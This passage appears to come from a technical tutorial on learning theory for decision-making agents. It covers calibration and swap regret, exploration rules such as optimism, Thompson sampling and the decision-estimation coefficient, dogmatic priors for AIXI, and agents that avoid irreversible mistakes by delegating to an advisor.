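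The remedy is to add noise to the forecast itself, with variance roughly proportional to 1/t in round t. The total variance then grows only as log T, but the noise is still enough to protect users with sharp thresholds. The algorithm has regret of about √T for every bounded proper loss and about log T for the smooth ones, including squared loss. However, its regret grows faster with the number of outcomes K, as K^(5/4) instead of √K. These bounds apply to ordinary regret, so swap regret can remain.

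### Unbiased forecasts where a user acts

A forecaster who knows some of the users' payoffs can tailor forecasts to their decisions. Decision calibration requires forecasts to be unbiased on the days when a given user takes a given action. For example, on the days when the trader leaves the stall open, the average forecast must match the frequency of rain, but individual forecast values may be wrong.

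Suppose there are ten days with a forecast of 0.1, of which three are wet, and ten days with a forecast of 0.3, of which one is wet. Each forecast differs from the frequency of rain by 0.2. A user of the weather game calls dry on all twenty days. Over those days the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.2, so this user has no swap regret. A trader who can cover the stall for 0.2 leaves it open at 0.1 and covers it at 0.3. Each choice costs 1 more over its ten days than the opposite choice would have, so the trader's swap regret is 2. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for the user of the weather game but not for the trader.

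The proof resembles the one for full calibration. A user's expected payoff from any action is a linear function of the forecast probabilities, so only the average forecast matters when comparing two actions over a set of days. If that average is correct on the days when the user took a given action, the user's estimate of how much better or worse each other action would have been is also correct on average.

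*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that makes forecasts unbiased on any chosen list of events. On an event that occurs in n rounds, the bias is at most about ln(d × N × T)/√n, where d is the number of outcomes and N is the number of events. The list can include every action of many users, because the bound grows only logarithmically with N. It can also include subsets of days, such as the days when a user leaves a stall open in winter.

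This approach is especially useful when there are many possible outcomes. Full calibration requires outcome frequencies to match every list of probabilities that the forecaster might issue, and the number of such lists grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) summarizes recent lower bounds showing that, with enough outcomes, reaching an expected calibration error of ε takes a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves a bound of this kind from the equivalence. If a forecaster could become calibrated faster, users could best-respond to its forecasts and reduce their swap regret faster than an established lower bound allows.

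Omniprediction extends the idea to comparators that use additional information. Gopalan and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The aim is to train one predictor that lets every user, with any loss in a given class, do about as well as the best rule in a benchmark class. For weather, the benchmark rules might choose an action based on the air pressure and the season. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) combines this with swap regret by allowing a different benchmark rule to replace each of the user's actions. Decision calibration ensures that the predicted losses are accurate for the user's own choices, and a second condition, decision cross-calibration, ensures that they are accurate for the benchmark rules' choices. Since the user always chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss, their actual loss can't be much higher than the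 benchmark's.

### Checking calibration from a sample

Evaluators have only a finite record of forecasts, on which Calibration Decision Loss can be large even if the forecaster is perfect. Bairaktari and colleagues consider forecasts drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3, each equal to the true chance of rain. In a finite sample all the forecasts differ, so the user who names a number each day could in hindsight replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it. The measured swap regret is then at least 1/9 a day, however large the sample. They conclude that no measure can both limit the swap regret of every best-responding user and go to zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster.

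Some earlier measures avoid the problem by excluding certain replacements, such as those that would reverse the order of two forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues change the users' behaviour instead. A user who rounds the forecast before responding puts many days in each group, so individual outcomes can no longer determine the replacements. With 8,000 forecasts and 20 bins, rounding and sampling each contribute an error of about 0.05, again leaving out constants. Balancing the two errors this way gives a measurement error that falls as T^(−1/3), the best rate among earlier measures that cover all replacements. Bairaktari and colleagues' new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, has a nearly optimal rate. Its guarantee applies to users who respond in the prescribed way, so an evaluator should check that the agent does so.

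### Next-token predictors as a basis for decisions

A next-token predictor gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* studies the case where the items are states of the world, such as price movements or an opponent's moves, and an agent acts on the predictions. The agent randomizes its actions with the exponential rule described earlier, but some predictors still cause high regret against the best fixed action. For example, if a model always gives rain a one-in-three chance, the agent calls dry almost every time and is almost always wrong if it rains every day.

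If the predictor can use the whole history, a simple addition prevents this. The modified predictor tracks the regret that the original model would have caused, and also the regret from forecasts based on counts of past outcomes. If the first exceeds the second by more than a set margin, the predictor switches permanently to the counts. The average regret on any sequence is then at most of order (log T)/√T for a fixed set of actions. On data from the source that the model has learned, a switch is unlikely. With A actions and a chosen constant α, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over whole sequences is at most A × T^(−α). With two actions, 1,000 rounds and α = 1, this limit is 0.002. (The abstract calls the distance exponentially small, but this theorem gives a power of T.)

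The margin is wide for short runs. In the same example, with payoffs between −1 and 1, to cause a switch at the end of the run, the original model's average regret must exceed that of the counts by about 0.35. Over a million rounds, the required gap is about 0.016. If the agent's payoffs are unknown, a version for two outcomes monitors regret at a grid of decision thresholds. It uses the same reduction to threshold decisions as U-calibration.

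The result changes when the predictor's context is limited to a fixed number of recent items. For a context half as long as the run, there is a model that no other model with the same context can repair, because every replacement either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has an average regret above 1/24 on some sequence. The proof uses a de Bruijn sequence, a cyclic sequence of bits in which every string of the context's length appears exactly once. One process always continues a string with the bit that follows it in this sequence, and another always continues it with the opposite bit. In both processes, every string of that length is equally likely, so the two can't be told apart from the context alone. A predictor with this context that imitates the first process well will therefore do badly on the second. Extending the context by Δ items makes a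 repair possible, with average regret of about 1/√Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The paper also shows that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can approximate the switching rule with four extra layers. In its experiments, a small transformer learned from sequences of 1,024 bits in which ones had probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. A second transformer learned from these sequences and from count-based ones on which the first had high regret. It had regret close to zero or below on all eight test sources. On the original source it matched the first model's regret of about −0.16, so it did better than any fixed action.

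The average distance between the original and repaired models' next-bit predictions was 0.020, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original trained from different random seeds. Over whole sequences, the distances were 0.76 and 0.42. The experiments therefore support the regret result better than the claim that repair barely changes the distribution. All eight test sources were random processes, so the experiments didn't measure regret against an opponent trying to defeat the model.

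### What these guarantees leave out

A calibrated forecast need not be informative. Noarov and colleagues point out that a constant forecast is calibrated if it equals the average outcome. If rainy and dry days alternate, forecasting a 0.5 chance of rain every day misses the pattern. The forecast is still calibrated over any even number of days, and nobody who best-responds to it has swap regret. An evaluator should therefore also ask for the forecaster's squared or logarithmic loss, or compare its users' results with those of rules that use more information.

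The guarantees also assume that the user's action doesn't change the outcome. In Hu and Wu's setting, the forecast and the outcome in a round may both depend on the past but not on each other. The bounds still hold if an opponent reacts to earlier forecasts. However, swap regret evaluates every replacement action on the outcomes that occurred, so it would miss the effect if covering the stall today changed tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a shop's calibrated sales forecasts give no guarantee about sales at a price the shop never charged.

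## When the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes

A shop that never tries another price may keep charging a worse one forever, even if one of its hypotheses is true. We can guarantee good decisions in this setting only if we have some reason to expect the agent to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

### A true hypothesis is not enough

Suppose action A always pays 0.5. Action B always pays 0.9 in a good world and 0.1 in a bad one. The agent's class contains exactly these two worlds, and its prior gives the good one a probability of 0.4. It expects B to pay

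0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

A short-sighted agent takes the action with the highest expected reward in the current round, which here is A. A pays 0.5 in both worlds, so the payment doesn't change the probabilities the agent gives them, and it takes A in every later round too. Its forecasts are always right, but if the good world is real, it earns 0.4 less per round than it would from the best action. Over 10,000 rounds its regret is then 4,000, while the square-root formula for settings where actions do not affect outcomes would limit it to 135.

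An agent that plans ahead also counts what a trial of B would teach it. One trial reveals the world. The agent then keeps B if it paid 0.9 and returns to A if it paid 0.1, so it expects 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 in each later round instead of 0.5. The trial costs 0.08 now and gains 0.16 in every later round. With a discount factor of β, the later rounds have a total weight of β + β² + … = β/(1 − β), so the trial is worthwhile if

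0.16 × β/(1 − β) > 0.08,

which holds when β is above 1/3. Waiting only delays the gain, so a planner with such a discount factor tries B in the first round.

The threshold depends on the prior. If the good world has probability w, below one half, trying B once lowers the expected reward in that round by 0.4 − 0.8w and raises it by 0.4w in each later round. The planner then tries B only if β is above (1 − 2w)/(1 − w). With β = 0.99, it never tries B if w is below about 0.0099. This choice is optimal under its prior, which makes the good world very unlikely. Its Bayesian regret is small, but its regret in the good world is 0.4 a round.

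### Incomplete learning by a patient planner

A planner may also abandon an action too soon after bad luck with it. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied this problem for a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing the demand at each. He showed that a seller who follows the optimal discounted policy may never learn the demand completely. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion et al. (1991) extended the finding to more general sets of actions.

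A noisy version of the example shows how this happens. A shop earns 0.5 per customer at its usual price. At a new price it would earn 1 per sale, and either nine customers in ten would buy or only one in ten would. The shop gives the better case a probability of 0.4 and has a discount factor of 0.9. A first trial is worthwhile, as it would be with any discount factor above 0.4. If the first customer refuses, the probability of the better case falls to 0.04/0.58, or 0.069. Even if a second trial were certain to reveal which case holds, it would be worthwhile only if that probability were at least 0.091. The shop therefore returns to the usual price and never learns anything more about the new one.

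Each sale multiplies the odds of the better case by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. The shop gives up as soon as refusals outnumber sales. If the better case is true, this eventually happens with probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, by the standard formula for a random walk. The shop then loses 0.4 per customer forever, even though its class contains the truth and its policy is optimal under its prior.

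### Accurate values for the agent's own policy

A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the true one learns the value of the policy it is following. The mixture bound still holds when the forecasts take the agent's actions as inputs, so the expected sum of the relative entropies d over all rounds is at most ln(1/w). The agent's forecasts of the next few observations therefore become accurate along the path it follows. With discounting, those observations determine almost all of its policy's value.

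This convergence is on-policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem of this kind for AIXI, from Hutter's 2005 book. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. In the two-action example, the agent's estimate for A is exactly right, but nothing corrects its estimate of 0.42 for B.

### Priors that stop a Bayes-optimal agent from exploring

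AIXI's prior depends on the length of each environment's description in a chosen programming language. For Solomonoff induction, the choice of language hardly matters in the long run because it changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI's decisions.

Their proof starts with any computable policy and any universal mixture, which gives every computable environment some weight. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first deviates. The resulting prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, gives the added environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

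While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their weights don't change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and value here is the discounted average reward. Deviating has zero value in the punishing environment, so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The expected value of following the policy is at least the policy's value under the original mixture. If that value is above ε, following the policy is the only optimal action.

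With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has a weight of 0.990. An agent whose policy earns 0.02 a round will keep to it even if some other policy earns 1. Its forecasts along the way are the same as those of the original mixture, so its prediction loss doesn't show that it is missing a better policy. The punishing environment contains a trap, but the real environment need not, because the agent's belief in the trap is enough to keep it from switching.

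Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They concede that this construction is unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. The dogmatic prior does not depend on the lifetime in this way, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to Bayesian mixtures that are not themselves members of the class. That version adds a punishing twin for each environment and gives the twin much more weight than the original.

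The theorem shows that a Bayes-optimal agent can act badly even when its prior covers every computable environment. It doesn't show that a typical agent will fail, because it relies on badly chosen priors. To guarantee that the agent acts well, we need a condition on the prior or a rule that makes the agent explore.

### Scheduled exploration, optimism and Thompson sampling

The simplest rule sets aside some rounds for trials. Suppose ten actions have fixed average rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries each one m times, then keeps the action with the best average for the rest of T rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a chance of at least 1 − 1/T that every average is within

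e = √(ln(20T)/(2m))

of the true value. The agent's final choice then loses at most 2e a round, by the same argument as for predicted rewards that are all within ε of the truth. The trials cost at most 10m, so the regret is at most about 10m + 2eT. For 10,000 rounds the best m is 183 and the bound is about 5,480. For a million rounds m is about 4,380 and the bound is 131,400. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it grows as T^(2/3).

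Trying every action equally often wastes rounds on actions that already look poor. An optimistic agent instead keeps an interval of plausible rewards for each action and takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. If every interval contains its action's true reward, this upper end is at least as high as the best action's true reward. The decision error is therefore at most the width of the chosen action's interval. An action with few trials has a wide interval, so the agent tends to choose it, and each trial narrows the interval.

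Adding up the widths for K actions bounds the regret by about √(8KT ln(2KT²)). For ten actions, the bound is about 4,150 after 10,000 rounds and 49,500 after a million. In the two-action example, an optimistic agent values B at 0.9 and tries it at once, losing at most 0.4 in total.

In each round of Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its Bayesian posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. In the two-action example, it draws the good world with probability 0.4. If the good world is real, the agent takes A for 1.5 rounds on average before it tries B, and loses 0.6 on average. If the prior probability of the good world is 0.01, the average wait is 99 rounds and the average loss is 39.6. The usual guarantees limit regret averaged over the prior, so regret can be much higher under a hypothesis with low prior probability.

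*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Thompson sampling as a way to alleviate AIXI's failures. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but the dogmatic prior is a counterexample. Thompson sampling still requires the real environment to have positive prior weight and, like the other two rules, requires that the agent be able to recover from a bad trial. The bounds above for equal trials and for optimism don't require a list of hypotheses, but they do require average rewards to stay fixed.

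Optimism and Thompson sampling also share the weakness of taking only actions that are best under some plausible hypothesis. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 levers gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent can instead spend a round on an inspection that gives no reward but shows which lever works. Inspection is not the best action for a single round under any hypothesis, so both rules try one lever after another and forgo about 500 in reward on average, while an agent that inspects first forgoes 1. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) mentions bandit problems of this type, in which extra actions reveal the right answer. The measure it proposes takes into account what an action would reveal as well as its reward.

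### The decision-estimation coefficient

In this setting, the agent knows a class of hypotheses that contains the true one. The true hypothesis fixes a probability distribution over rewards and observations for each action, and each round's reward and observation are drawn independently from the distribution for the chosen action. An action may be a complete policy for a many-step episode, provided each episode starts afresh.

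Let ĥ be the agent's current estimate of the environment. The decision-estimation coefficient for that estimate is

dec(γ, ĥ) = min over p, max over h, of the average of [V_h − r_h(a) − γ × D²(h(a), ĥ(a))],

where the average is over actions a that the agent draws with probabilities p. The parts of the formula have the following meanings.

- "Min over p" means that the agent picks the probabilities p that make the result as small as possible.
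- "Max over h" means that the result must hold for the worst hypothesis h in the class, given those probabilities.
- V_h is the expected reward of the best action if h is true, and r_h(a) is the expected reward of a. Their difference is the decision error.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the results that h predicts for a and those that the estimate predicts. It is the sum, over possible results, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no result in common.
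- The number γ sets how much decision error the agent will accept in return for one unit of prediction error.

The coefficient is the smallest upper bound that the agent can guarantee, under every hypothesis, on its decision error minus γ times the estimate's error. The coefficient of the whole class is the largest value over all estimates.

We can calculate it by hand for the two-action example. Suppose the estimate is the bad world, and the agent takes B with probability p. If the bad world is real, the decision error is 0.4p and the estimate is exactly right. If the good world is real, the decision error is 0.4(1 − p), and the distance is 2 whenever the agent takes B. The agent therefore wants the smallest possible value for the larger of

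0.4p and 0.4(1 − p) − 2γp.

The two are equal when p = 0.4/(0.8 + 2γ), which makes the coefficient 0.16/(0.8 + 2γ). With γ = 1, the agent tries B one time in seven and the coefficient is 0.057. With γ = 10, it tries B about one time in fifty and the coefficient is 0.0077. A short-sighted agent with the same estimate would never try B.

In the lever problem, suppose the estimate gives each lever an equal chance of being the one that works. If the agent inspects, the squared distance between the estimate's prediction and any hypothesis's prediction is 1.94, compared with an average of only 0.003 if it pulls a random lever. With γ = 1, inspecting with certainty achieves the minimum.

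The size of the coefficient depends on how much one action's result reveals about the others. For A unrelated actions, it is proportional to A/γ. If every result also shows the rewards the other actions would have given, as in the weather game, it is proportional to 1/γ regardless of the number of actions. For structured actions, which fall between these cases, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an efficient rule whose coefficient depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe the actions instead of the number of actions.

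Observations other than reward can matter as much as reward itself. Foster and colleagues consider episodes in an environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent sees the whole sequence of states, the coefficient is a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, divided by γ. If it saw only the total reward, the number of episodes it needed would grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

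### The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm

The algorithm that Foster and colleagues call Estimation-to-Decisions repeats these steps in each round.

1. An estimation method turns all the data so far into an estimate ĥ.
2. The agent finds the probabilities p that attain the minimum in the coefficient for ĥ.
3. It draws an action with these probabilities, observes the result and passes it to the estimation method.

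The proof of its regret bound is short. For each round, subtract γ times the squared distance between the truth and the estimate from the decision error, then add it back. The true hypothesis is in the class, so the difference is at most the maximum over the class, which the agent has made equal to the coefficient. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ T × dec(γ) + γ × Est,

where dec(γ) is the largest coefficient for any estimate the method might produce. Est is the total estimation error, the sum over rounds of the expected squared distance between the truth and the estimate for the action taken.

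Est depends only on the actions the agent takes, so an on-policy prediction bound is enough to bound it. The short-sighted agent also predicted accurately on-policy, but it chose its actions without considering what it would learn from them. Estimation-to-Decisions chooses p so that, under every hypothesis in the class, a large decision error comes with a large estimation error.

A Bayesian mixture with equal prior weights on N hypotheses can provide the estimates. Its expected total relative entropy is at most ln N, and squared Hellinger distance never exceeds relative entropy, so the expected value of Est is also at most ln N. This step uses realizability again, because the limit on relative entropy holds only if one of the hypotheses is true. The mixture is usually not one of the hypotheses, so the coefficient in the bound must cover estimates that are averages of hypotheses.

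Finding the best p can be a hard optimization problem. For A unrelated actions, there is an explicit rule called inverse gap weighting, which sets

p(a) = 1/(λ + 2γ × gap(a)).

Here gap(a) is the difference between the highest estimated reward and the estimated reward of a, and λ is the number between 1 and A that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes, the agent chooses uniformly at random when γ is near zero and always takes the action with the highest estimated reward when γ is very large. Under this rule, the quantity in the coefficient is at most A/γ for any estimate.

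### Ten actions and 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose the agent has ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true. With inverse gap weighting, the first term of the bound is 10T/γ. The estimation error is at most ln 1,000, or 6.91. So

regret ≤ 10T/γ + 6.91γ,

and the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal.

For 10,000 rounds, this happens at γ = 120. Each term is then 831, so the expected regret is at most 1,662, or 0.17 a round. For a million rounds, which is 100 times as many, γ is 1,203 and the bound is only ten times as large, at 16,623, or 0.017 a round.

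A larger γ makes the agent explore less. If one action has an estimated reward of 0.6 and the other nine have 0.5, then γ = 120 gives the first action a probability of 0.65 and each of the others 0.04. With γ = 1,203, these probabilities become 0.96 and 0.004.

Foster and colleagues state the coefficient for unrelated actions as A/γ in one place and A/(4γ) in another. Their proofs for inverse gap weighting and posterior sampling give A/γ. A/(4γ) is also correct for an agent that finds the exact minimum, which one can prove by measuring each action's reward from its average over the hypotheses instead of from the estimate. Using A/(4γ) halves both bounds.

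| Method for ten actions | Bound on regret, 10,000 rounds | Bound on regret, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials, then the best average | 5,480 | 131,400 |
| Optimism | 4,150 | 49,500 |
| Estimation-to-Decisions, inverse gap weighting | 1,662 | 16,623 |
| Estimation-to-Decisions, exact minimum | 831 | 8,311 |

These are upper bounds from short proofs, so the methods may rank differently in actual performance. The last two rows also assume a list of 1,000 hypotheses that includes the true one. With a million hypotheses, ln N doubles and both bounds rise by a factor of √2.

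For a very large class, ln N may be much larger than necessary, because an agent can act well without learning details that do not affect its choice. Another theorem in the 2021 paper replaces the logarithm of the number of hypotheses with the logarithm of the number of actions that are best under at least one hypothesis. The coefficient must then account for every average of hypotheses as a possible environment, but this makes no difference when the actions are unrelated. For ten actions the bound is 2√(10T ln 10), or 960 after 10,000 rounds and 9,597 after a million. (The paper prints a factor of 4 in this formula, but its theorem gives 2.) The proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists but does not construct one, which later work did.

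### Lower bounds

A large coefficient also means that every algorithm must have high regret on some hypothesis. Any algorithm run in a reference environment takes each action with some frequency. By the definition of the coefficient, there is a hypothesis under which those frequencies give a large decision error but results close to those of the reference environment. The agent cannot reliably distinguish that hypothesis from the reference environment, so it acts in almost the same way under both and has high regret under the hypothesis.

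The 2021 paper proves that, up to constants and logarithms, some hypothesis causes a regret of at least min(T × dec(γ), γ), for the γ that makes this minimum largest. Here dec(γ) is a local coefficient, which covers only hypotheses whose best reward is not much above the reference's.

In the hard case for ten unrelated actions, nine give a reward half the time and one gives a reward slightly more often. The lower bound on regret then grows as √(10T) over T rounds, which is 316 for 10,000 rounds and 3,162 for a million. With the published constants, the bound is below 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and below 1 after a million. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these constants are loose. The theorem is useful for showing that worst-case regret can't grow more slowly than this rate, but not for predicting how large it will be.

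For some classes, the result rules out practical learning. In one reinforcement-learning problem, the lower bound grows as 2^d even though the value of the best policy is a linear function of d known features. Any guarantee claimed for such a class must rely on a further assumption.

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) replaces the penalty with a strict limit. Its constrained coefficient is the smallest decision error the agent can ensure against hypotheses whose expected squared distance from the estimate is at most ε². Regret is at least about T times this coefficient with ε² near 1/T. A modified algorithm achieves regret of about T times the coefficient with ε² near Est/T, again leaving out logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies to expected regret and no longer needs the local restriction. It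 also allows reference environments that are averages of hypotheses, so the need to cover such averages is not caused by a weakness in the algorithm's proof.

The two-action example shows how much the change can help. With the original coefficient and Est at most ln 2, the regret bound is about 47 after 10,000 rounds and grows as √T, although a single trial of B would reveal which world the agent is in. With the strict limit and the bad world as the estimate, the agent needs to take B with probability just above ε²/2 to exclude the good world, so the constrained coefficient is 0.2ε². With ε² = 1/T, the total over T rounds is 0.2 for any T.

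The upper and lower bounds still differ by the estimation error, and neither always matches the best possible regret. For unrelated actions, the best possible regret matches the lower bound of √(AT). For rewards that are linear in d features, with actions anywhere in a ball, the best possible regret is about d√T, which matches the upper bound and exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √d.

### Environments that change between rounds

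The results so far assume that the same hypothesis is true in every round. In *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022) let an adversary choose the hypothesis from the class each round, in response to the agent's past actions. The comparator is now the best fixed action in hindsight. They prove that the coefficient still governs the regret when calculated for the convex hull of the class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its hypotheses, rather than for the class itself.

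The adversary can create any such average by drawing a hypothesis at random each round. In the two-action example, it could choose between the good and bad worlds with a biased coin. B's reward would then be 0.9 in some rounds and 0.1 in others, and its average could be anything in between. The agent can no longer tell from one trial whether B is better than A. If their average rewards differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² trials to tell which is better, and its worst-case regret grows as √T instead of staying below 0.4.

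In the 2023 result, the true environment is a single member of the class, and averages serve only as reference environments. Against an adversary, every average also counts as a possible true environment, which can make the coefficient much larger.

For unrelated actions with arbitrary rewards, the class already contains all its averages, so the adversary does not increase the coefficient. The same holds for linear and convex rewards, but not for Markov decision processes, the standard model of environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action. Even with finitely many states and actions, the coefficient of the convex hull is exponentially larger than that of the original class. A regret bound for a fixed Markov decision process therefore gives little information about regret when an adversary can change the process between episodes.

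The algorithm must change as well, because an agent that meets each hypothesis only once cannot estimate it. For unrelated actions, the standard method is EXP3, a version of Hedge that estimates the losses the agent did not observe and needs no list of hypotheses. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.1 and loses 0.5, it records a loss of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for that action and zero for the rest. On average, each action's recorded loss then equals its true loss. In the proof, the squared recorded losses add at most A per round, where A is the number of actions. The expected regret after T rounds is at most √(2AT ln A) for rewards fixed in advance. For ten actions, this bound is 679 after 10,000 rounds and 6,786 after a million.

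However, Foster and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that a single run of EXP3 has a constant probability of regret proportional to T, even though its expected regret is much lower. EXP3 also learns nothing about one action from another, so its bound is useless when there are millions of related actions. The algorithm of Foster and colleagues keeps the exponential weights but solves an optimization problem in each round to choose the action probabilities and how to estimate rewards. This lets it use the structure of the class, and its bound holds with high probability against an adversary that adapts to the agent's actions.

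## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Scheduled trials, optimism and Estimation-to-Decisions all use bad trials to gain information, and their bounds assume that a bad trial does harm only in the round or episode where it occurs. Some mistakes also do harm in every later round. A bound on total prediction loss does not exclude such mistakes. No learning rule can exclude them unless the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes or the agent has a source of knowledge besides trial and error.

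### One round can use up the whole prediction bound

Suppose a company can close a floodgate each day at a cost of 1, and a flood with the gate open costs 1,000,000. Its Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. One predicts that no flood will ever come. The other, which is true, has a prior weight of 2^−20 and predicts a single flood, on day 1,000. Both predict 999 dry days, so their weights don't change during that time. On day 1,000 the agent still gives a flood a chance of one in 1,048,576. Leaving the gate open has an expected cost of 0.95, which is less than the cost of closing it, so the agent leaves it open.

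The mixture bound limits the agent's excess logarithmic loss over the true hypothesis to ln(2^20) nats, or 20 bits. The agent loses nothing on the dry days and exactly 20 bits on day 1,000. The bound holds throughout, and the average loss over a million days is 0.00002 bits per day.

The gate has no effect on the weather, so the square-root conversion applies. It bounds regret over the 1,000 days at about 167 million, which is so high because the bound grows with the largest possible loss. The actual regret is about one million. Average regret also goes to zero in the long run, but the company may not survive the 100 million days the average takes to fall to 0.01 a day.

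A stricter target is needed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) requires subconstant regret, which means that total regret must go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. In its model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that runs an avoidable risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds has low regret by the usual standard, because the risks add up to √T and their average goes to zero as T grows. But with 10,000 rounds, the risk is 0.01 a round and the chance of survival is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44.

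### Two environments that no policy can handle

An agent must go left or right in the first round. In the left-good environment, going left brings a reward of 1 in every round forever, and going right brings 0 forever. In the right-good environment, right brings 1 and left brings 0. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left. It has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both environments. Over T rounds, its expected regret is

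(1 − p)T in the left-good environment and pT in the right-good one.

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. The agent's prior, discount factor and exploration rule can affect the regrets only through p, so they cannot change this bound.

In this example, the agent's class contains the true environment. With equal prior weights, the agent's total excess logarithmic loss is at most one bit, since the first reward reveals the environment. Choosing a prior that favours the right direction requires outside knowledge of the environment.

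### What the no-trap conditions exclude

Most regret bounds exclude irreversible mistakes by assumption. In a bandit environment, the result of a round depends only on that round's action, so a bad trial loses at most one round's reward. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that any class of bandit environments is learnable. A shop whose customers remember a high price and never return is not a bandit environment.

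*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of bounds for episodes. In the first, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, so a mistake loses the agent at most one episode's reward. These bounds don't cover a robot that can permanently damage itself. In the second, lasting damage is possible, but the regret for each episode counts only the reward the agent could still have gained when that episode began. If an agent enters a trap in the third of 1,000 episodes, it gets no reward from the remaining 997, but its regret from the trap is at most one episode's reward.

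A finite environment is communicating if, from every state, some policy eventually reaches any other state with certainty. Classes of such environments are also learnable, even if the agent sees only part of the state. However, the condition doesn't limit how long recovery takes. An environment can be communicating even if one state has a single exit that opens with a chance of one in a million per round. An agent that enters this state has a 1% chance of leaving within 10,000 rounds, so for a run of that length the state is a trap.

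If none of these conditions holds, ordinary exploration is dangerous. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is fatal. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 0.00005.

### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

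Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter argued in 2020 that this danger comes from the guarantee itself. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy, measured from its current history onwards, approaches the value of the best policy. They conclude that an agent that achieves this in every computable environment will end up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They assume that the true environment is computable and that the best achievable value in it does not approach the highest possible reward.

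To see why, suppose the agent stops testing a certain behaviour. Some other computable environment matches everything the agent will ever see, but would give the highest possible reward forever once the agent tried that behaviour. The agent acts identically in both environments, so it permanently falls short of the best policy in the second. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it must keep testing the behaviour, even if the behaviour would destroy it. If the agent always retains at least some fixed chance of carrying out the destructive behaviour, it will eventually do so. It can avoid this only by losing the ability, which is what incapacitation means here. The assumption about rewards is necessary because an agent that already receives the highest reward has no reason to test anything.

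The argument does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and it does not apply to agents with a weaker guarantee. It also shows that asymptotic optimality guarantees little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note that an agent that has made the wrong choice in the two-environment problem counts as successful by this standard, because every action is equally good from then on.

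### Delegating to an advisor

In any round, Kosoy's agent can let an advisor choose its action, and it sees what the advisor does. Each of its hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one hypothesis must be true. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run. In every state, it must also have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

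Under these conditions, any action the advisor might take is free of traps, and the agent uses this to test whether an action is safe. The agent uses Thompson sampling, but it keeps each hypothesis it draws for a block of rounds. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would never take that action under at least one of the remaining hypotheses. If so, it delegates to the advisor instead.

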